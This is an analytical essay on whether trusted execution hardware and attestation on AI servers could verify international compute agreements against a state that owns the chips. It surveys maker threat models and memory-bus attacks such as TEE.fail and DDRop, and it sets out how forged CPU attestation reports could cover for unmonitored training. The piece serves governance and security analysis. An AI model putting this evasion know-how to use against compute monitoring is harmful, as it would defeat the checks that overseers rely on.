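# Can commercial trusted execution hardware resist a state that owns it?

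## What trusted execution promises, and what changes when the owner is the suspect

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed to keep a user's code and data out of reach of everyone else with access to the machine. That includes the machine's operator, who can normally read and change anything in memory. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that train large AI models, brought the feature to its graphics processors (GPUs) in 2023. The industry sells it as *confidential computing*, mainly to companies that want to rent computers in the cloud without exposing their data to the provider.

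TEEs can also produce *attestations*, which are statements about a chip's identity, its configuration and the software it has loaded, signed with a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check an attestation remotely. Some AI governance researchers propose using attestation to verify international agreements on AI computing. Two rival states could each check what the other's chips were doing, without either having to let foreign inspectors read its code. But the state under suspicion would own the chips, so it could take some of them to a laboratory and examine them for as long as it liked.

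### How an AI server attests to its software

An AI server typically has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and feed in data, and up to eight GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic. The protected area has to cover both kinds of chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the chip maker's own white paper, explains how.

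On the CPU, the unit of protection is a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. Cloud companies run many of them on one physical server, managed by a program called the hypervisor, which can ordinarily access them all. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP remove that access by having the processor isolate and encrypt the confidential machine's memory.

The protected environment then extends to the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its own memory and encrypts its data traffic with the CPU. The cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, hides the content and attaches a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also count messages, so a replayed message fails the check. NVIDIA also restricts maintenance access. Data-centre servers contain a small management computer through which technicians can normally control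 everything in the machine, but in confidential mode it can read little more than the card's health data. Confidential mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, from which an observer could infer what the chip is working on. In the older Hopper generation, the links between GPUs carried data unencrypted when eight of them worked together. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links.

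A remote party still needs some way to tell a real protected machine from an imitation. On an NVIDIA GPU, attestation runs like this:

1. At the factory NVIDIA gives each GPU its own pair of cryptographic keys. The secret half sits in fuses on the chip, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the public half.
2. When the GPU starts, a fixed mechanism in the silicon (the *root of trust*) checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and the chip runs no other firmware. Along the way it records *measurements*. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of some code or configuration that comes out different if even one bit changes.
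3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a session key with the GPU, so that the two can exchange messages privately.
4. The driver requests a report. The GPU signs its measurements with its attestation key and returns them. The request carries a fresh random number, so an old report won't pass for a new one.
5. Checking software follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release of its firmware and driver.
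6. The same software queries an online NVIDIA service to learn whether the company has revoked the chip's certificate, as it would after hearing that a key had leaked.

The driver lets the user's programs run on the GPU only after the GPU passes the check. The CPU signs a separate report on the confidential virtual machine with its own key. The remote party needs this report too, because otherwise the GPU's good report might come through a virtual machine that the operator has tampered with.

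The measurements cover only a set of registers that NVIDIA chose as important, because measuring every bit of state in a GPU and working out the right value for each would be impractical. A measurement also identifies only the software that the machine loaded, not what that software did afterwards. Anyone who wants to know that has to get the machine to load a program that keeps an accurate log, and rely on the hardware to stop the operator from interfering with the program while it runs.

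### A rule that chips could help to verify

A *compute agreement* is an agreement between states that limits how they use AI chips or requires them to disclose that use. For example, two states might agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations unless they notify each other first. The state that owns the hardware and must show that it complies is the *prover*, and the state that checks is the *verifier*. In a treaty between two AI powers, each state would be both prover and verifier.

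An H100, the main Hopper GPU, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, a plausible figure for a large training run, reaching the cap takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 100,000 GPUs working for 29 days. No single chip's report could reveal a breach, so the verifier has to add up logs from whole clusters over weeks. It also has to trust that each chip ran the agreed monitoring program the whole time, and that the program counted correctly and distinguished training from ordinary use of a finished model. A state that declared 300,000 such GPUs and sent false logs from a third of them could reach the cap about once a month without being detected.

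Attestation covers only the chips the verifier knows about. A hidden data centre sends no reports, so the verifier has to look for it using satellites, purchase records and informants.

### Where agreement between states stands

In early December 2026, no two states had a compute agreement such as a training cap. The talks between the United States and China come closest, though not very close. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round, and the next was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Mint's *Trump's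 Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent's agenda was to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a way for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication about safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Neither government has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge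 of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) when a fourth meeting of the year was days away.

None of these announcements includes a figure for computing or any provision for verification. Even the incident channel needs preparation, according to Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that the September results may already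 be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The United States and China are also quarrelling over chips, which directly affects attestation. Bessent said that NVIDIA's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own chips. Whoever makes a chip also makes its keys and publishes its reference values. If Chinese data centres run on Chinese chips, an American verifier would have to accept signatures that depend on companies Beijing can command. A Chinese verifier checking NVIDIA clusters in Texas would have the same problem, since one American company supplies the certificates, the reference values and the revocation service. A manufacturer under government orders could help produce false attestations without anyone attacking a chip. The two sides would therefore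 have to agree on who makes the keys, and who supervises the work, before the strength of the hardware mattered.

### The owner as suspect

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe protecting users' data from the "owner/operators of the systems" as part of confidential computing, but the owner they have in mind runs a cloud business. Their reasons for using the technology are commercial and regulatory: privacy law, the cost of data breaches, and companies that want to pool data but don't trust one another with it.

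A customer of such a business worries about a curious technician, a hacked hypervisor or another tenant on the same server. The provider has signed a contract and can be taken to court, and it would lose other customers if it were caught opening servers to read their memory. The TEE adds to these legal and commercial restraints. The white paper mentions restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ordinary ways to secure a data centre, and they do protect a cloud customer. When the prover is a state, the guards, technicians and network staff all work for the suspect, and the entry restrictions keep the verifier out.

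The state can also spend years on an attack and buy extra chips to practice on, destroying them and learning from each failure until it has a method it can use later. Revocation doesn't help much against this. Academic teams publish when they break a TEE, so the maker can patch the flaw or revoke the affected keys, but a state that extracts a key will keep that secret, and the online service will continue to report that the certificate is good.

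The verifier is better off than the cloud customer in one respect. No TEE can stop an owner from cutting the power or the network connection, and a customer whose provider does that loses the service. A verifier notices when the reports stop, and an agreement can treat unexplained silence as a breach. The agreement would have to tolerate some honest failures, because hardware breaks all the time in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A prover could try to hide its cheating within that allowance.

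### Keeping a secret and telling the truth

Confidential computing makes two promises that need to be considered separately once the owner is the suspect. The first is secrecy, meaning that the operator can't read what is inside the TEE. The second is that the attested claim is true, so if the report names a certain program on a certain chip, that program is running there unaltered.

A hospital that sends patient records to a cloud server needs them to stay secret. If the provider can read the server's memory, that secrecy is lost, even if every attestation was accurate. But a state that trains its own model on its own chips chose the training data and already has the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. It would gain nothing by reading them out of its own TEE. To exceed the cap unnoticed, it needs a false log that passes as a true one.

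The prover could produce a misleading attestation report in two broad ways. It could extract the attestation key from a chip and use it to sign reports about a computation that never took place, while the real chips trained the forbidden model. Or it could leave the key in the chip, let the chip measure the agreed monitoring program correctly, and then tamper with the program or its data while it runs. An extracted key is more useful, because software can copy it and sign with it indefinitely. How useful depends on what extraction costs and whether one chip's key can be used to sign reports for other chips.

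The two promises are still connected, because every attestation depends on keeping one key, a few hundred bits long, secret. The chip's owner can know everything else that passes through the chip without making attestations unreliable. A TEE attack that exposes a tenant's data is serious for a cloud customer, but it matters to a verifier only if the same weakness also exposes the attestation key or lets the attacker change the computation.

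The verifier sometimes needs ordinary secrecy too. An agreement might require the prover to run the verifier's safety tests on its own models, and if the prover could read the test questions in advance, it could train the models to pass. The prover wants assurance that the monitoring program won't send its model weights abroad. It can get most of that assurance by inspecting the program and, because it owns the building, controlling what leaves it.

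### What "state-funded" means

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, offer a scale for the resources behind an attack. It has five levels of *operational capacity*, starting with an amateur who spends several days and up to $1,000. The top two levels belong to states:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
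|---|---|---|---|
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | about 100, with experience in the relevant professions | one year | up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | about 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | several years | up to $1 billion |

These figures are for a single operation, and at both levels the attackers can also use infrastructure and legal powers that the state already has. At OC4, $10 million spread over a hundred people is $100,000 each, which covers roughly a year's salary and little else. But a state with a chip industry already has microscopes and people who can use them, so the operation doesn't have to pay for them out of its own budget.

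RAND designed the scale for attackers who want to steal weights from an AI company. They begin outside the company's network and buildings, so they must spend part of their budget on getting in. The report recommends confidential computing to such companies, and in that case the machine's owner is the defender. A prover that attacks its own chips already has access to them. It doesn't have to evade guards or recruit an insider, so even an operation at the OC4 level could put all its effort into the silicon and the wires around it. NVIDIA's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" of that kind from what its confidential mode defends against.

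## The physical attacks that chip makers exclude

A *threat model* is a maker's statement of which attackers its product should withstand. The threat models for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel TEEs all assume that the operator may control the ordinary software on the machine. The makers promise much less against an operator who physically attacks the hardware. An AI server often combines NVIDIA's GPUs with a CPU from AMD or Intel, so a verifier has to consider two threat models that don't fully match.

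### Where each maker draws the line

Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode covers. Their main example is a tap on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and its CPU. Engineers routinely attach recorders to this connection when they debug new hardware. An attacker could do the same, but the recording would be useless because the GPU encrypts the traffic.

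NVIDIA's stated goal extends beyond PCIe to keeping a user's data and code safe from *interposers* on DDR memory. An interposer is a device that sits between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic, and DDR is the type of memory that servers use alongside the CPU. NVIDIA can't meet the DDR part of this goal alone, because the confidential virtual machine keeps its data in the CPU's memory. The white paper leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU makers, both of which exclude interposers from the attacks they defend against.

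In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumed that the hypervisor, the firmware that starts the server and every plugged-in device might be malicious and working together. It also covered one physical attack, *cold boot*, in which someone takes the memory chips and reads them offline. It left out attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, which it called "very complex" and thought would need "a significant level of local access and resources". AMD's table of threats gave the example of an attacker who corrupts memory but had no entry for one who only reads data from the bus. In *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides, Singh excluded a broader group of attacks, those on "voltage/data buses while system is running".

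In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three interposer attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for Battering RAM, and said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both bulletins refer the reader to the 2020 table, although TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus and does not alter it.

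Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, which its statement describes as attacks on SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a single program. Intel said a 2021 publication had already excluded such attacks from what its memory encryption protects against. Against someone with physical access, that encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection", so the processor can't detect whether memory has been altered or replaced with an old copy. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It extended its position to the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), which works on newer Xeon processors with DDR5 memory. Some newer Xeons have an integrity mode that Intel recommends as a defence against Battering RAM, which redirects memory accesses. Intel doesn't offer that mode as a defence against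 the other two attacks, which only observe memory traffic.

NVIDIA's white paper doesn't specify which attacks count as sophisticated, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) does. Because NVIDIA publishes few details, the researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out how the H100's confidential mode operates from patents and from the GPU's exchanges with NVIDIA's software. They assume an attacker can tamper with traffic between the CPU and GPU, install different firmware, or remove the card from the server. They exclude opening the chip package, and therefore probing the connections inside it or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is sealed in the same package as the GPU's processor. They reason that modern packages have many layers and dense wiring, so the work is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

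Gu and colleagues also say that the GPU inherits the CPU's threat model. The virtual machine on the CPU holds the code and data before the GPU receives them and has the privileges to configure the GPU, so breaking into it also undermines the GPU's protection. The TEE.fail researchers demonstrated this consequence, stating in The Hacker News (2025) that attestation keys taken from CPUs let an attacker compromise NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads "without any TEE protections." So even if a GPU package is as hard to open as Gu and colleagues believe, a prover with an interposer may not need to open it.

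NVIDIA's own response is less clear. CyberInsider reported that all three companies had acknowledged TEE.fail and were evaluating mitigations and changes to their threat models, but for AMD, at least, this doesn't match the bulletin.

### What an exclusion means in practice

A maker that excludes an attack doesn't promise to test its product against it or to fix the product if the attack succeeds, though it may still do both. In August 2026 AMD disclosed a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on its security processor, a component that SEV-SNP treats as fully trusted. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), but it had been shipping fixes since November 2025. It also listed firmware updates for an earlier attack, BadRAM, in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. Some versions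 of BadRAM need no physical access, which gave AMD another reason to fix it.

New firmware could deal with both of those, but it can't change how a processor already in a server encrypts its memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, concludes that a weakness to interposers lasts for the lifetime of the hardware.

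The exclusion also doesn't appear in an attestation report. A verifier checks that the firmware is current and that the maker hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. The TEE.fail researchers extracted some of their keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", so machines that were open to the attack still passed these checks.

The list of exclusions also doesn't show how difficult an attack is. AMD called bus attacks very complex in January 2020. Less than six years later, academics carried one out with off-the-shelf equipment costing under $1,000, and SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* describes another that cost even less. AMD's view of the resources required was either wrong from the start or badly out of date by then.

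The view that GPU packages are too risky to open could turn out the same way. It is better argued, since Gu and colleagues name the physical obstacles, but they didn't test it, as their experiments dealt with software and data transfers. The risk of ruining the chip also matters more to a thief who wants the data on one particular machine than to a state with chips to spare.

### The case for leaving it to the guards

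Intel and AMD expect data centres to provide the physical protection that their chips lack. AMD recommends "physical security best practices" in its BadRAM bulletin. Intel says that anyone who relies on a TEE should understand how well the machine is physically protected.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains why excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a large commercial provider. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and round-the-clock surveillance. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, but somebody has to get the equipment past the guards, fit it to a live server and bring the results out, and anyone involved might talk. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She thought a threat model that tries to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether was "a bad one". In her view,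 the technology exists to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and no provider would risk a business worth billions on its staff keeping quiet. Secret Labs, which runs TEEs in commercial clouds, went further and called physical access there "essentially impossible", though it had a commercial interest in reassuring customers.

The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he grants that the attacks need physical access but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers' own publications partly support him. NVIDIA's goals included protection against DDR interposers, and AMD wrote in 2020 of customers who want to protect their work from the cloud administrator. Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied under Schneier's post that TEEs are mainly useful for keeping out malicious software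 and for proving what a machine is running. He argued that a CPU can hardly protect a whole server against every physical threat, and that doing so would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of hardware security modules, which are sealed devices for storing keys.

For a customer of a large cloud company, the makers' side of this argument is stronger. The provider has strong reasons to keep interposers out, and the TEE handles most remote threats. But the customer needs to know that the server is in the provider's guarded data centre, and an ordinary attestation doesn't show that. The Ritual developer could boot Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement, and its Intel TDX attestation would look the same as one from a Google data centre. Several blockchain networks learned in 2025 how much this mattered. According to the same post, every network that published a response to the attacks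 either already controlled who could run its machines or started to.

Intel has designed a partial remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it had not shipped when the developer wrote, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a server is in the possession of the company that claims to run it.

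Neither remedy protects against the provider's own government. The post points out that a state can order a provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. The state can then get physical access to the hardware without sneaking anything past the guards.

### When the guards work for the suspect

A state that owns the data centre has that kind of control from the start, and its guards would help attach the interposer. It also has no customers to lose. The Ritual developer concedes that Glaze's argument depends on a particular legal and business setting and doesn't fully apply in others.

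The risk of exposure still restrains a state, but less strongly. One of the people doing the work might defect or talk to a foreign intelligence service, so the state can keep the group small and choose people with security clearances. A cloud company has no such control over technicians who happen to find a strange device in a server.

The remedies designed for cloud customers don't work well here either. With Platform Ownership Endorsement, the prover would sign a statement that it controls its own processors, but the verifier already knows this, and the prover's control is the source of the problem. Proof of Cloud is closer to what a verifier needs because it relies on people inspecting the machines, and the verifier could insist on sending its own inspectors. But a visit establishes only where a server was on that day. The prover could wait until the inspectors had left to carry out a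 15-minute attack, so someone would have to watch the machines continuously. Proof of Cloud plans to add continuous monitoring but had not deployed it at the time of the post.

So Schneier's objection applies better to a verifier than to the cloud customers he was writing about. This doesn't make the makers dishonest. AMD and Intel had both published limits on their protection against physical attacks years before 2025, and a company that sells to cloud providers may reasonably decide that stronger protection isn't worth the cost. A verifier that uses the product for another purpose is subject to the same limits. It can still expect the TEE to stop a prover that uses only software, provided the chip has no exploitable bugs, but no one promises it protection against interposers or opened packages. Stopping software attacks helps somewhat because it forces the prover to put people and equipment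 next to the machines, but a state can do that easily.

### Rubin and the outlook for certification

NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation extends the protected area from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA calls the first rack-scale TEE, as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. This would help a verifier because the prover's operators would have fewer unprotected links to tamper with.

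It is less clear whether Rubin does anything about the attacks that NVIDIA excludes. VentureBeat reported that the rack "encrypts every bus", but its article doesn't cover attackers who open a package or mention encryption of the HBM inside one. Certification could provide some of the missing evidence if an independent laboratory attacked the chips and reported how much effort they withstood. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* has a table of Blackwell benchmarks to support the company's claim that confidential mode keeps up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but it contains no test of physical resistance.

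In Rubin racks, NVIDIA is responsible for protecting the CPU's memory because it makes the Vera CPU and can't leave that job to Intel or AMD. Its goal of stopping DDR interposers therefore now applies to its own product. Encrypting every bus isn't enough to show that NVIDIA has met that goal, because AMD and Intel were also encrypting the memory traffic that researchers intercepted in 2025.

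## Memory outside the chip package

Intel and AMD left two protections out of their server chips because both would have reduced speed and memory capacity. In 2025, researchers who intercepted encrypted memory traffic exploited these omissions without breaking the cipher.

A server keeps most of its working data on modules that plug into the motherboard, so the data crosses exposed wiring whenever the processor stores or fetches it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD protects this data. Encryption engines sit in the memory controllers, the part of the processor through which all memory traffic passes. They encrypt data on its way to the modules and decrypt it on its way back, so the cores work on ordinary data while the modules hold only *ciphertext*, the encrypted form. Each confidential virtual machine has its own key, which a separate security processor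 on the same chip generates and never releases unencrypted. Someone who stole the modules and read them once would have to break AES, the standard cipher, which nobody knows how to do.

### A cipher that repeats itself

Someone who can watch the wires of a running machine has an easier task because the encryption is *deterministic*, which means the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the value stored. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the cipher takes the physical address as an extra input, so the same value produces different ciphertexts at different addresses. A value rewritten to the same address still produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

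In this example, a memory has two blocks, A and B, that each hold one digit. A program writes to them four times, and an observer sees only the ciphertext. The last column shows what the observer would see if the processor mixed a fresh random number into every write.

| Write | Block | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Randomised ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7 | K2 | K2 |
| 2 | A | 3 | Q9 | Q9 |
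| 3 | A | 7 | K2 | F8 |
| 4 | B | 7 | M4 | M4 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can tell that block A held the same value after the first and third writes. This is of little use alone, but the machine's owner often knows some of the values that a program will store. Once it has matched the ciphertext K2 to 7, it can recognise every later 7 in block A. With enough such matches, it can piece together a secret the program is using without learning the encryption key. Randomised encryption prevents this because repeated values no longer produce repeated ciphertext.

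The other missing protection is *freshness*, a check that memory returns its latest contents. Suppose an attacker makes block A keep K2 after the second write, when it should hold Q9. The processor decrypts K2 to 7 and continues, since K2 is valid ciphertext for that key and address. If block A held the running total of a program that monitors training, the total would now be too low, and the machine would sign a log that understated the computation. Randomised encryption wouldn't prevent this, because an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly if the attacker restores its old random number too.

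### Why server chips lost these protections

Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, had both protections. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel dropped them on servers. Four Intel engineers wrote the paper, which the company first published in 2021.

To check freshness, the processor can keep a counter for every block and change it at each write. The chip can't hold that many counters, so they sit in the same exposed memory as the data, where an attacker could restore an old block together with its old counter. The older SGX solved this with a tree of counters in which each layer protected the one below it, up to a top layer small enough to stay inside the processor. Each access to protected memory then required checking a path through the tree.

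Adding one layer to the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight, according to Johnson and colleagues. The move from personal computers to servers raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, a factor of 2,048, so a tree of the same design would need four more layers. The processor has to access memory again for each layer that isn't in its cache. The counters also take up space. If each 64-byte block needed 16 bytes for its counter and an integrity tag, for example, a terabyte of data would need another 256 gigabytes, not including the upper layers.

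The engineers looked for ways to shrink the tree and then decided to remove it, leaving only a small encryption delay on each memory operation. They added defences against malicious software with less overhead. One spare bit in each line of memory marks whether the line belongs to SGX, and firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same physical location. They also recorded that the new design gave up some protection, keeping data confidential only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data". An interposer on a running server sees the ciphertext repeatedly as the data changes.

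Intel kept replay protection on the link between two processors in the same server. This adds much less overhead than protecting memory against replay, because both ends of a link can count the messages as they pass, whereas memory needs a separate record for every block.

A similar problem affects CSV, a TEE made by the Chinese company Hygon. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, found that the extra input to CSV's memory cipher repeats within each 64-byte block, so someone who can read the encrypted memory can detect equal values even when they are stored side by side. An American verifier that accepted Hygon processors in Chinese data centres would therefore have to worry about this weakness too.

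### Three attacks in one autumn

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the repeated ciphertext. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so software can reach protected data through the unprotected one. The table compares the three attacks.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers from | Georgia Tech, Purdue University, van Schaik LLC | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue University, van Schaik LLC |
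| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX); AMD servers (SEV-SNP) | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What they obtained | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; protected data on AMD servers | Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
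| Access assumed | Physical access to the server | Brief physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap, and an announcement by KU Leuven gives the cost of Battering RAM. Intel compiled the list of Xeon generations vulnerable to TEE.fail. The poster *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports tests on fifth-generation Xeon and on AMD's Zen 5.

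Older estimates of the cost were far higher. In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, presented Membuster, which recorded the addresses that a protected program used and inferred secrets from the pattern without decrypting the data. Chuang and colleagues trace a figure of about $170,000 for the equipment to that work, and call such numbers vastly overestimated. Their own setup used parts from second-hand marketplaces and cost less than a hundredth of that, so this attack may never have been as expensive as defenders assumed.

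The verifier should worry most about the attestation keys. On Intel servers, an Intel-signed program certifies attestations for both SGX and TDX, and its key passes through main memory while the program runs. Once Chuang and colleagues had the key, they could sign any report they liked for software running without protection.

AMD's design did better on this point. Its security processor signs attestation reports and keeps the key on the chip, and TEE.fail did not extract it. But TEE.fail did recover signing keys that ordinary software was using inside a confidential virtual machine, on processors with *ciphertext hiding*, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory. Ciphertext hiding closes the leak to a hypervisor but not to a device on the memory bus, which the ciphertext still crosses, so Asad and colleagues are only partly right to credit the feature with closing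 the leak. A monitoring program that signed its logs with a key held in memory could lose that key in the same way, even though AMD's attestation key was safe.

Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, gives every participating machine the same master key and relies on SGX to keep it hidden. Chuang's team also obtained this key by attacking the application on one machine, without attacking Intel's attestation software. Fixing only that software would therefore not be enough, and an agreement's monitoring program would also have to protect its own secrets.

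### How a forged CPU report vouches for a GPU

None of the three attacks extracted anything from a GPU. They still weaken the GPU's attestation, because the verifier relies on the CPU's report to confirm that the agreed monitoring program controls the GPU.

If the prover can sign CPU reports itself, it can describe a confidential virtual machine that doesn't exist and attach a real GPU report, and both signatures will pass verification.

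Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software packages inside TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. The team presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as its own and passed NVIDIA's check, while the work ran without TEE protection. NVIDIA's certificate service had nothing to revoke because the GPU was genuine and its key had not leaked.

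A prover might not need a second GPU. Confidential mode protects the channel between a GPU and the virtual machine that controls it, so if that virtual machine is unprotected, its owner can choose what the GPU computes. The prover could obtain an accurate firmware report from the GPU and then use the same GPU for a forbidden training run for the next month. The false evidence would be the CPU's report about the monitoring program, and a compute agreement depends on that report.

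### Newer attacks in 2026

An attacker using TEE.fail risked being noticed because the equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) removed both problems with a compact interposer board that runs at the full speed of DDR5 memory and takes minutes to install. The board cost under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

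DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness check on encrypted memory. It drops chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The attacker never has to decrypt the data, so stronger encryption alone would not prevent this. The attack also doesn't require a bug in the protected virtual machine's software.

The attack gave the researchers full control of a protected virtual machine on Intel TDX, and they used it to forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. Like the 2025 attacks, this one requires control of the server's software and brief physical access to the hardware, and a state that owns the machine has both. Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

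In the same month another team published *Mior* (2026), which breaks AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. It misleads the chip's security processor during start-up so that some memory protections never take effect. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. TEE.fail had not managed this on AMD processors, even with an interposer. Makers can often fix a start-up flaw with new firmware, but they can't use firmware to add a freshness check that the hardware lacks.

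### What it would take to repair the encryption

Randomised encryption would stop WireTap and TEE.fail. The processor would have to store a random number or a counter for every block and fetch it again to decrypt, which adds memory traffic. No Intel or AMD server processor offered this for its main memory by late 2026. The older SGX did, but Intel has discontinued it on consumer chips. Sakurai attributes this partly to performance and considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel told Chuang's team that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, can't change the encryption, so existing servers will keep what they have.

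Intel has shipped a partial repair, an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel offers it against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode attaches a 28-bit tag to each block of memory, so a random forgery would pass about once in 268 million tries. The tag uses no ordinary capacity because it sits in the spare bits that server memory carries for error correction. But it doesn't hide repeated ciphertext or record when the data was written. If a write never reaches memory, the old data and tag stay in place and should still match.

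Both makers also check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD added its check in response to BadRAM, and its attestation reports now show whether the check was completed, so a verifier could require it. Battering RAM evades such checks by creating the overlap after start-up. Johnson and colleagues had warned of this limit in 2021, writing that Intel could not add hardware that detects overlaps at run time inside the protected region.

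A full freshness check would stop DDRop and Battering RAM, but it would require the tree of counters again. It is hard to estimate how much a modern version would slow a server, because Johnson and colleagues published no percentages and nobody has sold a terabyte-scale version to measure.

A verifier might not need a terabyte of protected memory. Intel removed the tree because cloud customers had begun to run whole applications inside SGX. A monitoring program that counts operations and signs logs could be small enough to fit in the older SGX's 512 megabytes, together with the attestation software and the GPU driver. The rest of the server's memory could use encryption without the tree, since the prover already knows its own training data. Limiting the tree to a small region would avoid much of its overhead in speed and capacity, but a chip maker would have to build that region into a server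 processor, and its commercial customers have little reason to ask for one.

Programmers can also work around deterministic encryption by combining each sensitive value with a new random number before storing it, so that the same value never reaches memory in the same form twice. This takes extra computation and storage for every value it covers, and a single overlooked routine can reveal the secret. TEE.fail recovered AMD signing keys from a version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though that version took the usual precaution of keeping its running time independent of the key. Careful programming could protect a small monitor, but Intel would also have to rewrite its attestation software. Randomizing stored values wouldn't help against DDRop. A program could compare memory with a record of what it last wrote, but it would have to store that record where the owner couldn't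 restore an old version.

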